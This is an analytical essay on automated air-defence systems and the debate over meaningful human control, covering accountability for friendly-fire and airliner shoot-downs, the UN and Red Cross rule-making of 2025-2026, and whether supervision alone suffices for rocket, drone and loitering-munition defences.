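| Designers and buyers | How the computer classifies tracks, and what crews can change | Leaving a known defect in place | Tests had shown before 2003 that Patriot could mistake aircraft for missiles |
| Commanders | Settings, firing mode and arrangements for friendly aircraft | Choosing settings that do not suit the area | Criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad for Iraq |
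| Operators | Whether to stop an engagement | Ignoring clear evidence in time to act | An Army board thought an officer should have aborted the missile that hit the F/A-18 |

An operator who had only a few seconds and a false track to go on may have done nothing wrong, even though the last person involved is the easiest to blame. Hawley objected to the proposed reprimand over the F/A-18 for a similar reason. A commander who left a system in automatic mode under busy air routes may bear more of the responsibility, even if the commander was asleep when it fired.

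Prosecuting any of them would be difficult. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, and the people involved in a mistaken interception usually believed they were stopping a weapon. Commanders can be criminally responsible for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but a computer is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. The commander would have to answer for activating the system or choosing its settings.

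Designers are even harder to hold legally responsible. After the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655, relatives of some of the dead sued the US government and companies that had helped build Aegis. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, partly because US law bars claims arising from combat activities in wartime. A similar suit over a fault in automatic firing software would face the same obstacle.

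The state remains responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no individual deserves punishment. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the flight's Iranian victims, without accepting legal liability. Such compensation does not depend on finding one person to blame, so it suits accidents in which many people made small errors, but it gives them less reason to be more careful.

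The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS placed responsibility for the lawful use of AI on the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This leaves out the people who built and bought the system. In the 2003 F/A-18 case, interference between radars created the false missile, and nobody in the control station could have corrected that fault.

### How the UN talks treat existing air defences

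Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. A group of government experts has done most of the drafting.

The *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), dated 18 December, seems to be the last full draft made public before the final negotiations. It describes such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon can still fit this description if people set the target criteria beforehand, or if it sometimes destroys only objects.

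Phalanx in automatic mode almost certainly fits the draft definition, despite the word "lethal". A government seeking to exclude it might argue that the gun does not "identify" anything, since it checks only how an object moves. But a similar argument would exclude many simple weapons that choose their own targets. The draft also allowed for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems", which gave states another way to seek an exemption for air defence.

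At the final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, states argued about how broad the description should be. They mostly debated general wording rather than particular weapons, but several proposals would have affected air defence. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records South Korea's suggestion to add the words "with lethal force" or "causing death to a person". Either phrase could have excluded systems that fire only at rockets and shells. South Korea offered the change as a way to satisfy other delegations, not as an exemption for air defence.

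Ireland opposed describing weapons by what their makers designed them to do, because it thought this would create a loophole. Panama pointed out that the law of war protects civilians from injury and property damage as well as death. New Zealand worried that the word "lethal" could make the description too narrow, and Germany also preferred a broad one. These countries may not object to Phalanx, since they could accept that it is an autonomous weapon and still conclude that navies use it lawfully.

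The group seems to have chosen the broader approach. In a machine-made UN transcript, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the description depends on what a system "is capable of" doing, not on its primary function or what it was designed to do. He added that the group had considered proposals based on purpose but had not adopted them. On this reading, the description covers an air-defence system with an automatic mode even while its crew approve every shot.

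Türkiye accepted the text but recorded its interpretation that one provision did not rule out autonomous functions, including self-protection, within limits that a person had already authorised. This interpretation would cover a ship's automatic missile defence, for example. Türkiye also emphasised that the description was without prejudice to future understandings, so states could still seek an exemption later.

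#### What the draft rules would require

Under the December draft, states may not use weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit. Other autonomous weapons are lawful with "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure by:

- limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- making sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time;
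- preventing the system from significantly changing its own mission settings, including through real-time machine learning;
- keeping the weapon within a defined perimeter and using it only against military objects.

States should also train operators and take steps against automation bias. None of this requires a person to approve each shot. A well-run Aegis ship already does most of it through its doctrine, its test runs with the weapons disabled, and its firing key. A Patriot battery with the broad settings of 2003 would have had more trouble complying, because those settings did not keep it from firing at friendly aircraft.

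The limit on machine learning could affect future systems more. If an adaptive system rewrote its own target criteria during an attack, a person would have to approve any significant change. That could slow the response to a new kind of drone, but it would also keep supervisors from having to oversee a system whose rules had changed without warning.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, but it may not keep all of the December wording. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs.

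### The Red Cross's proposed limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a binding treaty with stricter rules. In a working paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. Other autonomous weapons could attack only "military objectives by nature", meaning things that are military in themselves, such as missiles and warships.

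These proposals would not restrict most air defence, because rockets, shells, cruise missiles and fighter aircraft are all military by nature, even though shooting down a fighter may kill its pilot. Crews would need settings that kept the system from firing at airliners, which are not military by nature.

Small drones are harder to classify. Many armed groups attach explosives to quadcopters that anyone can buy in a shop. The restriction might forbid automatic fire at such a drone if it counts as military only because of how it is used, but one could equally argue that adding a bomb turns it into a weapon. A treaty would need to settle this, because cheap drones are among the weapons most likely to arrive in numbers too large for a crew to approve each shot.

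The ICRC also wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. Phalanx's simple test of speed and course should comply with such a ban more easily than a learned classifier would.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the experts' report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries supported that aim, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to a Reuters report relayed in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

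The meeting ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The experts will spend two years developing an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate" in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

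The new mandate requires the experts to produce an instrument rather than just keep talking, but it does not commit any state to accept limits on air defence. The United States and Israel depend on automated air-defence systems, and either could block a text that threatened their use.

States that want faster progress could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, where they would not need consensus. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. However, a treaty agreed outside the convention would bind only the states that joined it, and the main makers of automated air defences might stay out.

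## Does supervising the system count as meaningful human control?

Supervising an air-defence system can amount to meaningful human control when people set narrow rules beforehand, the system follows them predictably, and few other things in the sky resemble its targets. Watching the screen adds little by itself if the supervisor has only seconds to stop a shot. Writers disagree mostly about when people must exercise control. Some think they can do so by deciding in advance what the system may fire at, while others think somebody must be able to judge each target when it appears.

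### An open-ended standard

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. Its director, Richard Moyes, later said the group left the meaning loose to open "a space for discussion and negotiation". In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) think the ambiguity helped, because governments could support the idea before agreeing on what it required.

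There is still no agreement on how much human control to require. According to Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026), some accept "sufficient" or "appropriate" human involvement, while others want stricter "meaningful" control. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* notes that many people find the phrase "meaningful human control" vague and impractical. The idea still has supporters inside the US armed forces, although their policy uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". In *The End of the Loop*, for example, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the Pentagon should keep AI under meaningful human control.

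The answer can depend entirely on how meaningful human control is defined. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman would require people to deliberate about the target before every attack, which rules out automatic firing. *Meaningful Human Command: Towards a New Model for Military Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) defines it as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees the system and can intervene. Anyone with a working stop switch would come close to meeting that definition. Moyes and the political theorist Heather Roff set a minimum between these two. They say a person who presses "fire" because a computer prompts them, without understanding what is happening, is not in control.

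Two studies from 2020, one by SIPRI and the Red Cross and the other by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, describe much the same three elements of control:

- technological: the design limits what the weapon can target and makes it predictable;
- conditional: commanders limit where, when and for how long it operates;
- decision-making: a person understands the weapon, supervises it and can switch it off.

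Both studies call for technological, conditional and decision-making elements of control, but neither ranks them. An air-defence system in automatic mode can be strong on the first two and weak on decision-making, so whether it counts as being under meaningful human control depends largely on how the elements are ranked.

Whether a weapon is autonomous is a separate question. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes what it calls the standard view, which matches the Pentagon's definition. On that view, Phalanx in automatic mode is autonomous but could still be under meaningful human control. Article 36 excludes that combination because it defines lethal autonomous weapons as those that operate without such control.

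### The case that supervision is enough

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wants to ban many autonomous weapons, but in 2020 it wrote that Iron Dome and Phalanx seem to be under meaningful human control. It gave three reasons: the systems work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, they target munitions rather than people, and a person can override them.

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic makes a more general argument in *What’s Wrong with Wanting a “Human in the Loop”?* (2022). As Davidovic puts it, an Aegis commander who chooses doctrine for each kind of threat is turning intentions into the ship's behaviour without making every decision. A soldier might decide to fire at someone who is in enemy territory, wears an enemy uniform, carries a rocket launcher and is approaching a friendly base, while a base's defence system might fire at anyone who meets the same conditions.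 If the information is equally good, Davidovic sees no moral difference between picking out one target and describing a set of targets in advance, so the choice should depend on which method works better. The argument is easier to accept for air defence against rockets, because nobody is aboard the target.

Decisions made in advance may even be better than decisions made under pressure, because they leave time to deliberate and can keep somebody responsible. Devitt argues that people can feel responsible for results long after they acted, as a gardener does at harvest. But someone with a tiny role inside a fast system may lose the awareness and freedom that responsibility requires. Devitt calls such a soldier a "cooked apple", who should not take the blame. An Aegis captain preparing doctrine is in a much better position to deliberate and take responsibility than an officer with five seconds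 to approve a shot.

*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) compares supervising an automated system with archery. An expert archer cannot steer the arrow after releasing it, but controls the shot by preparing it, sensing the wind and firing in a lull. The paper adds that operators must know that their system is reliable and suits the situation.

Amoroso and Tamburrini quote a more exact definition from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A commander controls an outcome if there is an order with these two properties in all relevantly similar situations:

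1. If the commander gives the order, the outcome occurs.
2. If the commander does not give the order, the outcome does not occur.

Suppose a captain on an empty sea orders Phalanx into automatic mode and a missile approaches. The gun fires only because of the order, and it would still have fired if the missile had come from a slightly different direction. The captain therefore controls the outcome, although nobody approved the shot.

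Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, argues that armed forces can permissibly use some weapons that select and engage targets without human supervision. If he is right, a supervised system should be easier to justify. But a weapon could be permissible without being under meaningful human control, so this argument may make the standard less important rather than show that supervision meets it.

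### The case that supervision is not enough

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts make the strongest opposing case in their 2021 report, *Meaning-less Human Control*. They use "meaningless" in two senses: a person at the console may be unable to affect the outcome in any considered way, and human control has come to mean less as computers have taken over more tasks.

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 systems that at least 60 states have used: 11 close-in weapons, 11 systems that defend a wider area and 6 that defend against ballistic missiles. They recorded each system's history, upgrades and automated functions and, where they could, its response time and how many targets it can handle at once. They use these last two figures as rough indicators of how hard the operator's job is. Five of the close-in systems reportedly need about six seconds to fire after detecting a target. Russia's S-400 needs 9 or 10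 and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once. The designers of India's missile defence have described it as so automated that a person may be needed only to abort an interception.

They then studied shoot-downs involving four systems and concluded that a person needs three things to exercise meaningful control over a particular attack:

- an understanding of how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses;
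- an understanding of the situation around the target;
- the capacity to question the system's output instead of trusting it too much.

Operators must also be able to abort. To question the system's output, they need information from another source, such as intelligence reports. Bode and Watts want international law to make these conditions hard limits on the development of autonomous weapons.

Bode and Watts regard control at the moment of use as decisive because earlier limits can fail. Even when commanders restrict a weapon's targets, area and hours of operation, it can fire at the wrong aircraft. The person at the console then needs enough time and knowledge to notice the error. They accept that design and operating limits matter, but do not think these can make up for a supervisor who cannot judge the target.

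Bode and Watts's most ambitious claim is that practice has lowered the accepted standard of human control. In their account, engineers automate a little more with each upgrade, armed forces get used to it, and other states buy the upgraded systems. A small role for the operator eventually seems normal, though nobody has argued for it. Diplomats then treat air defence as unproblematic and may write the same low standard into new rules. As an example, Bode and Watts cite a 1987 US law that requires an "affirmative human decision" before certain missile defences fire. Nobody has defined the phrase, and Hawley says the law has had little effect.

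Bode has continued to develop this argument. In her contribution for HCSS (2025), a Dutch research centre, she cites a 2023 article in which she contrasts norms that arise from practice with norms that states debate in public.

### How far the evidence supports Bode and Watts

The catalogue is better evidence of what these systems can do than of how crews use them. Bode and Watts relied on manufacturers' publicity, government fact sheets, think-tank reports, databases and the press. They warn that their entries are indicative, that companies may exaggerate, and that crews may not use all the automated functions. A six-second response time describes how fast the system can act, but a crew facing a slow aircraft may have minutes to respond.

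Bode and Watts also chose the 28 systems deliberately rather than at random. SIPRI had already listed 56. Bode and Watts selected theirs to cover different types and makers, and to include both systems that others had called unproblematic and systems that had shot down airliners. They left out some, such as Russia's A-135 missile defence, because too little information was public. This is a reasonable way to explore the subject, but it cannot show how common a problem is.

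Watts was later more cautious in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a British parliamentary committee in April 2023. He acknowledged that outsiders generally cannot verify the operator's role in authorising a strike. He wrote that operators "appear" to have lost awareness of the situation "on certain occasions", which is much weaker than saying that human control has become meaningless. He still maintained that existing practice has shaped what people consider appropriate.

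The case studies have a different weakness, which is that no outsider knows which firing mode the crew used in one of them. That case is Malaysia Airlines flight 17, which a Buk missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. The missile came from territory held by Russian-backed separatists, and the launch vehicle was apparently working without its usual command and radar vehicles. The other cases are the Patriot, *Vincennes* and flight 752 shoot-downs.

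Of all these shoot-downs, only the Patriot's destruction of a US Navy F/A-18 clearly happened in automatic mode. Bode and Watts themselves think the Iranian crew that hit flight 752 probably fired manually, because an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile to meet the criteria for automatic firing. Most of the evidence therefore concerns people who chose to fire. It supports the claim that operators often lack time and information, but it does not show that supervising a system is worse than approving each shot.

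Bode and Watts also say their cases are representative of others, including the downing of Korean Air Lines flight 007 in 1983. But a Soviet fighter pilot shot down that airliner, so the incident is poor evidence about automated systems.

Studying only failures also leaves out the occasions when a supervisor stopped a mistake or the settings prevented one. One well-documented failure is enough to prove that a person at the console does not guarantee control, but it cannot show that most supervisors lack it.

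The accepted standard of human control has a mixed history. The US Army's reversal on Patriot's automatic mode fits a gradual lowering of the standard, but the Air Force's restrictions after the 2003 shoot-downs went the other way. Britain accepted automatic air defence without accepting automatic attack. The rules for its Afghanistan campaign prohibited the Brimstone missile from picking its own targets, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person select them.

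The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' view of Phalanx may be the best evidence that the standard for meaningful human control has been lowered. The campaign advocates such control and accepted a brief chance to override the weapon as part of it. But it also gave reasons, such as the difference between targeting munitions and targeting people, so this could be a deliberate exception rather than a standard that slipped unnoticed. To tell which, researchers would need to know how officials justified automatic modes when they bought the weapons, and few such records are public.

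### Can rules written beforehand cover the unexpected?

Himmelreich's definition works only if the commander can tell which situations are relevantly similar. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that this gets harder as the commander knows less about the battlefield. The captain on an empty sea can be fairly confident about this, but a Patriot commander with thousands of friendly flights overhead cannot foresee every combination of broken equipment, unusual routes and false tracks.

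For the same reason, they reject the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach, which treats control at the planning stage as sufficient. They think it may work for known targets in known places, but not for targets that appear unexpectedly. Air defence falls between these two cases, because crews know what kinds of weapon to expect but not when they will arrive or what else will be in the sky.

Devitt proposes advance directives for weapons, modelled on medical ones, but acknowledges that much research finds no link between medical directives and the outcomes that matter to patients. Conditions change quickly near the end of life, and patients and doctors rarely discuss every possibility in enough depth. Devitt warns that armed forces should take this evidence seriously.

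Devitt replies that a machine can be confined to a few functions that people have planned for, and will not deviate from them. This answers the worry that the system might not follow its instructions. But a system that always follows its instructions will keep applying a rule after the situation that justified the rule has changed.

Still, a rule can prevent some mistakes that nobody foresaw. Suppose a captain allows automatic fire for 20 minutes, within 10 km of the ship, at approaching objects faster than 250 metres a second. Someone must renew the permission after eight shots. The system won't fire at a lost light aircraft because it is too slow, even if nobody considered that case. The limits on time and shots force someone to reassess the situation before a fault can cause many engagements. But the system could still fire at a damaged friendly jet flying home at 270 metres a second.

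A commander's general instruction to hold fire whenever something seems unusual would work only if the sensors detected something unusual. The computers classified both the false missile over Iraq in 2003 and the machine-gun fire near Gaza in 2018 as ordinary targets, so such an instruction would probably have made no difference.

Schraagen (2024), in *Bounded Autonomy*, argues that every system is autonomous only within bounds. This usefully corrects talk of weapons that act entirely by themselves. But the bounds on an air-defence system may be wide or badly chosen, so their existence alone does not prove that anyone has meaningful control.

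### Would approving each shot do any better?

Approving each shot meets Bode and Watts's conditions only somewhat better than supervision does. The operator's understanding of how the system chooses targets depends mainly on training and how simple the system is. A sailor supervising Phalanx in automatic mode can know its whole targeting rule, whereas a Patriot officer could approve every shot without knowing that the computer sometimes mistakes aircraft for missiles.

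Approval does a little more to help the operator understand the situation, because the operator has to look at each track at least briefly. But looking at a track is not enough to understand it. In July 1988 the US frigate *Sides* had much the same radar data on Iran Air flight 655 as another US warship, the *Vincennes*. The captain of the *Sides* did not fire, because the aircraft had not behaved like a combat aircraft. Specialists on the *Sides* recognised the airliner's civilian transponder code at almost the moment the *Vincennes* fired.

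This supports the view that judgement at the moment of use can save lives. But both captains had the chance to exercise that judgement, and an earlier decision had pushed them towards firing. After an Iraqi attack killed 37 sailors on the *Stark* in 1987, the Navy loosened its rules of engagement and expected captains to act aggressively if they genuinely believed they were under threat. Those earlier rules partly shaped the final decision, so it is hard to treat that decision as decisive by itself.

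Requiring approval has its clearest advantage when operators doubt the computer, because they can prevent the shot by doing nothing. But operators need a reason to doubt it, whether they approve each shot or supervise the system. An upgrade to the French Crotale system added an infrared camera, which its manufacturer says lets operators see whether an object is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. An independent view like this could help a supervisor as much as an approver, if there is time to look.

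#### When adding a person makes things worse

Davidovic points out that some systems work less well when a person has to approve their actions, particularly defences that must react faster than people can. If safety is the reason for requiring approval, the requirement makes little sense where it reduces safety.

The effect of requiring human approval depends on how often the computer is wrong and how much time the approver has. Suppose an air-defence system engages 1,000 targets in a heavy missile attack, and only one engagement is a mistake. An approver who catches half of all mistakes but is too slow for one genuine threat in five prevents half a mistaken shot on average and lets about 200 missiles through. Now suppose that 18 percent of the 1,000 engagements are mistakes, as with Patriot in 2003, and that the approver has more time and is too slow for only 5 percent of the genuine threats.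 If the approver still catches half the mistakes, approval prevents 90 mistaken shots and lets 41 threats through. Apart from the 18 percent, these numbers are invented. Approval is clearly harmful in the first case, but could be worthwhile in the second if the mistaken shots would hit crewed aircraft.

Davidovic's other objection is that human control may be an illusion even when operators have plenty of time. Developers test a weapon together with its operators. If the operators wrongly reject the computer's advice, developers change the display or the training until they accept it. Davidovic imagines testers who distrust a correct identification because a nearby object looks like a school bus. The developers remove the distracting image and the results improve, but the operator is now more likely to agree with the computer because the developers have decided what the operator should see.

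Displays that encourage operators to agree with the computer without helping them catch its errors are a serious problem for both approval and supervision. The danger is greatest when developers measure success by how often operators accept the computer's advice. Developers could avoid much of this problem by testing displays on many cases in which the computer is wrong. A display that merely encourages agreement will score badly on these tests, and developers could then keep the information that helps operators catch errors.

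Comparing error rates may also leave out respect for the people affected. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this respect requires people to make decisions about human life, even when a machine might make fewer mistakes. Their objection has little force when the target is a rocket, but more when it is a crewed aircraft, because firing kills the pilots whether or not the decision was right.

Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, accepts that people can control AI weapons in several ways and calls for carefully classifying these types of control, so that policies can specify which one they require. An air-defence policy could then distinguish between writing the doctrine, activating it, watching the screen and approving a shot, instead of calling all of them human control.

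### Matching the control to the weapon and its use

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a single standard of human control for every weapon. They want people to perform three roles. As a "fail-safe actor", a person should be able to prevent a malfunction from harming civilians. As an "accountability attractor", a person should be criminally responsible if the weapon's action amounts to a crime. As a "moral agency enactor", a person, not a machine, should make decisions that affect others' lives, bodies and property.

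How much human control is needed depends on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. One scale of human control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, has five levels.

| Level | Who does what | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | The computer suggests targets and a person chooses | By default |
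| 3 | The computer selects a target and a person must approve | By agreed exception, such as for crewed targets in places without civilians |
| 4 | The computer selects and engages, and a person can stop it | By agreed exception, only for defence against uncrewed objects |
| 5 | The computer selects and engages without further human involvement | Not allowed, except perhaps within extremely narrow limits of space and time |

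States would agree on exceptions in the form of "if–then" rules. For example, if a system defends only against uncrewed objects and operates in a predictable enough setting, then people may supervise it at level 4. Weapons with features that make them less predictable, such as learned decision-making, would need more human control. Weapons not covered by an exception would stay at level 1 or 2.

Phalanx would probably qualify for level 4 when defending a ship against missiles on the open sea. Patriot in Iraq in 2003 would have been much less likely to qualify. Its automatic mode covered only ballistic missiles, which are uncrewed, but a false track still led it to kill a pilot. A rule that restricted only the intended target would have allowed that mode. The requirement for a predictable setting matters at least as much as the limit on targets, and Patriot should have failed it because the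 airspace was full of friendly aircraft.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's model is stricter than US policy on crewed aircraft. The Pentagon's exemption for "materiel targets" seems to include them, but Amoroso and Tamburrini would not allow a system to fire at them under supervision alone. They consider human approval of each shot sufficient only in places without civilians, such as parts of the high seas. Over a country with civilian air traffic, a person would have to select the aircraft or choose it from a list. But if only one aircraft is on the screen, choosing it from the computer's list is almost the same as approving the computer's recommendation.

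Their acceptance of level 4 is also hard to reconcile with the supervisor's role as a fail-safe. They warn that faster weapons can make supervision illusory and that people trust a machine too readily when all they can do is override it. A supervisor with three seconds to stop a mistaken shot at a mortar round offers little protection. The exception is still defensible because a mistake in the right setting usually wastes some ammunition, while waiting for approval could kill the people being defended. But the protection comes mainly from the narrow settings and clear surroundings.

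People still make the decisions that affect others' lives, because they choose which towns to protect and where debris may fall. Bode and Watts could object that this counts planning as control at the moment of use, and the two are different. But a rule that required considered judgement of every mortar round would leave a base without an effective defence. Their three conditions would work better as a test for whoever turns the automatic mode on. The test could require that person to understand the system and the surrounding air traffic, to have information from outside the system, and to turn the mode off when any of these is lost.

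Any such rule would be hard to check, because a simple change of setting can move the same system from level 3 to level 4. Amoroso and Tamburrini want states to notify one another of proposed exceptions, justify them and accept verification. Governments are unlikely to reveal their exact settings, but they could disclose more about what operators do. The United States has already briefed the UN expert group on how its C-RAM system works and what its operators do, and Watts has suggested the briefing as a model for Britain.

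## Can the same kind of supervision be used for other weapons?

Armed forces can reasonably use system-level supervision for some other weapons, mainly those that destroy drones and missiles near a defended place. The case is much weaker for weapons that search for vehicles, and weakest for weapons aimed at people. Decades of automatic fire at rockets and missiles provide evidence about the conditions in which crews used it, but most other weapons work in different ones.

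### What makes supervision workable against rockets

Six conditions help to make system-level supervision workable against rockets:

- The target is an object that moves in a distinctive way. An unguided rocket follows a fast, predictable arc, so a fairly simple test can pick it out, and a correct shot kills nobody on board.
- The area is bounded. The system fires only near the place it defends, so the crew can learn what normally flies there and ask friendly aircraft to stay away.
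- Few harmless objects look like the target. The computer therefore has few chances to make a fatal mistake, however fast it works.
- The crew can switch the system off. This may come too late for the first aircraft fired at by mistake, but it can save the second.
- The crew can test the system repeatedly where they will use it, as Aegis crews do when they run their doctrine against local traffic with the weapons disabled.
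- Not firing does great harm. A missed rocket may kill people within seconds, which can justify some mistaken shots.

A strength in one condition can partly make up for a weakness in another. For example, Phalanx's crude test of speed and course is good enough on the open sea, where few other objects in the sky resemble a target. An off switch does little to make up for a sky with many such objects, because a supervisor often has only seconds to use it.

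### How base rates change the share of mistakes

Suppose a classifier detects 99 percent of threats and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless objects. How often its alarms are right also depends on the base rate, the share of all objects that are hostile. If that share is *h*:

Share of alarms that are right = 0.99*h* ÷ (0.99*h* + 0.01(1 − *h*))

The table applies this to 10,000 objects.

| Share hostile | Threats flagged | Harmless objects flagged | Alarms that are right |
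|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,405 | 5 | 99.95% |
| 50% | 4,950 | 50 | 99% |
| 1% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 100 | 9% |

The classifier is equally accurate in every row, and each harmless object has a 1 percent chance of setting off an alarm, but the lower rows have far more harmless objects.

Better software helps, but it has to be much more accurate. For 99.9 percent of alarms to be right when 1 percent of objects are hostile, the classifier could flag only about one harmless object in 100,000. To show this with 95 percent confidence, testers would have to test it on about 300,000 harmless objects without a false alarm.

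The share of objects that are hostile also changes the supervisor's job. When 95 percent are hostile, only about one alarm in 1,900 is wrong, and people are bad at catching mistakes that rare. Half the alarms are wrong when only 1 percent of objects are hostile, so the supervisor would have to judge every alarm, which amounts to engagement approval. System-level supervision therefore works best when few alarms need correcting.

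The share of tracks that are hostile can change within minutes at a single site. A radar near a border may detect only birds and aircraft on a quiet night and mostly rockets during a barrage. If an Aegis captain activates doctrine only when expecting an attack, more of the tracks are likely to be hostile at that time. In March 2018, Iron Dome launched interceptors at machine-gun fire while Hamas was holding an exercise, not attacking.

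Whether to fire depends on the stakes as well. If *p* is the chance that the target is hostile, *B* the harm prevented by destroying a real threat and *C* the harm done by destroying something harmless, firing does more good than harm when:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

If a missed rocket does 99 times as much harm as a wasted interceptor, firing is worthwhile when the chance that the rocket is real exceeds 1 percent. If a correct shot saves one life and a mistaken shot kills one civilian, the chance that the target is a real threat must exceed 50 percent. It must be higher when waiting is safe, because an immediate shot then prevents less harm. This calculation leaves out limits set by the law of war, but it shows why a system could properly fire at a suspected rocket and hold fire on a suspected attacker when the two are equally uncertain.

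### From Safeguard to Patriot

Patriot is an example of engineers adapting one weapon's automatic firing mode for another. An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, the defence against nuclear missiles that the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once Safeguard had permission to start engaging, its computer ran most of the battle.

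Hawley thinks this was reasonable for Safeguard, whose task was to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Almost nothing harmless would have been flying there, and one missed warhead could have destroyed a city. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly and civilian aircraft also fly, so its computer has many more chances to misidentify something.

In 2003 Patriot's automatic mode was set for ballistic missiles, much the same kind of target as Safeguard's, but the surroundings had changed. Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 coalition flights. That error rate was 200 times lower than the 1 percent in the example above, but the base rate was so low that nearly a fifth of its engagements were mistakes. The comparison somewhat understates Patriot's error rate, since many of those flights never came near a battery.

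This is only one case, and the evidence from it is mixed. Safeguard never fought, so Hawley's view that its automation suited its mission is a judgement about the design. Patriot performed well against real missiles in 2003, but the mode's success against missiles was a poor guide to its safety for nearby aircraft.

### Applying the conditions to other weapons

The ratings in this table are rough judgements about typical use.

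| Weapon | Distinctive object as target | Bounded area | Few lookalikes | Off switch | Tests where used | Great harm from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket defence | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Counter-drone gun or laser at a base | Partly | Yes | Depends on the site | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Interceptor drone | Partly | Partly | Depends on the site | While the radio link works | Partly | Often |
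| Loitering munition aimed at radars | Yes | Partly | Partly | While the radio link works, if it has one | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Swarm hunting vehicles | Partly | Partly | Rarely | Only if the link reaches every drone | Rarely | Rarely |
| Weapon aimed at people | No | Sometimes | No | Varies | Rarely | Sometimes |

#### Counter-drone weapons and interceptor drones

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, asked on a podcast in March 2026 who could oppose a laser that shoots down drones by itself while soldiers sleep on their base (SecurityWeek, *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*). Most of the conditions hold for such a laser. It defends a fixed place, it targets objects, the guards can test it every day and switch it off, and a missed drone could kill many people.

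The number of harmless objects that could be mistaken for hostile drones depends on the base. At a desert outpost under nightly attack, most small drones nearby may be hostile. Beside an American city, nearly all of them will belong to hobbyists, businesses or the base itself, and radar may also pick up birds. A mistaken shot usually destroys somebody's drone, although a beam that misses could endanger an aircraft behind the target. If a drone is detected early, there are also several minutes to decide whether to shoot. The base could keep one person on watch to approve shots at single drones, and save the automatic mode for large groups.

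An interceptor drone rams an enemy drone or explodes beside it. In one way it is easier to supervise than Phalanx, because a supervisor with a working radio link can turn the drone away. Its camera may also give a much better view of the target than radar.

An interceptor drone leaves the defended area, perhaps to chase its target over a town, and designers have to decide what it does if an enemy jams its link to the supervisor. If it abandons the chase, the enemy can defeat the defence by jamming, but if it carries on, nobody is supervising it. A fixed boundary and a time limit would keep some human control over a drone that carries on. Over a front line where both sides fly similar drones, an interceptor would also need a reliable way to recognise its own side's drones.

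#### Loitering munitions

A loitering munition flies around until it finds a target and then dives into it. Israel's Harpy has been able to find and attack radars by itself since the early 1990s, according to Just Security. A radar can be detected by its transmissions, so Harpy meets the condition of a distinctive target unusually well. It meets the other conditions less well. It searches enemy territory, where its operators cannot rehearse against local traffic or close the area to civilians. An attacker can also often wait and strike a radar later, unless that radar is guiding missiles at the attacker's aircraft.

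Newer munitions use cameras and machine-learning software to look for a wider range of targets. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia deployed one called the V2U in February 2025, and that it can work without radio control. It can reportedly choose its own targets. If so, nobody supervises it after launch. Ukraine is at war with Russia, and its report does not establish how often the V2U attacks targets that no person chose.

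Learned software also makes it harder to apply test results from one place to another. *Hands on the Trigger*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives the example of a model trained on overhead pictures of Houston, which would do worse in Germany or Russia because the landscape differs. The group considers jammed communications the strongest military case for autonomy, but nobody can stop a weapon's mistake while its communications are jammed.

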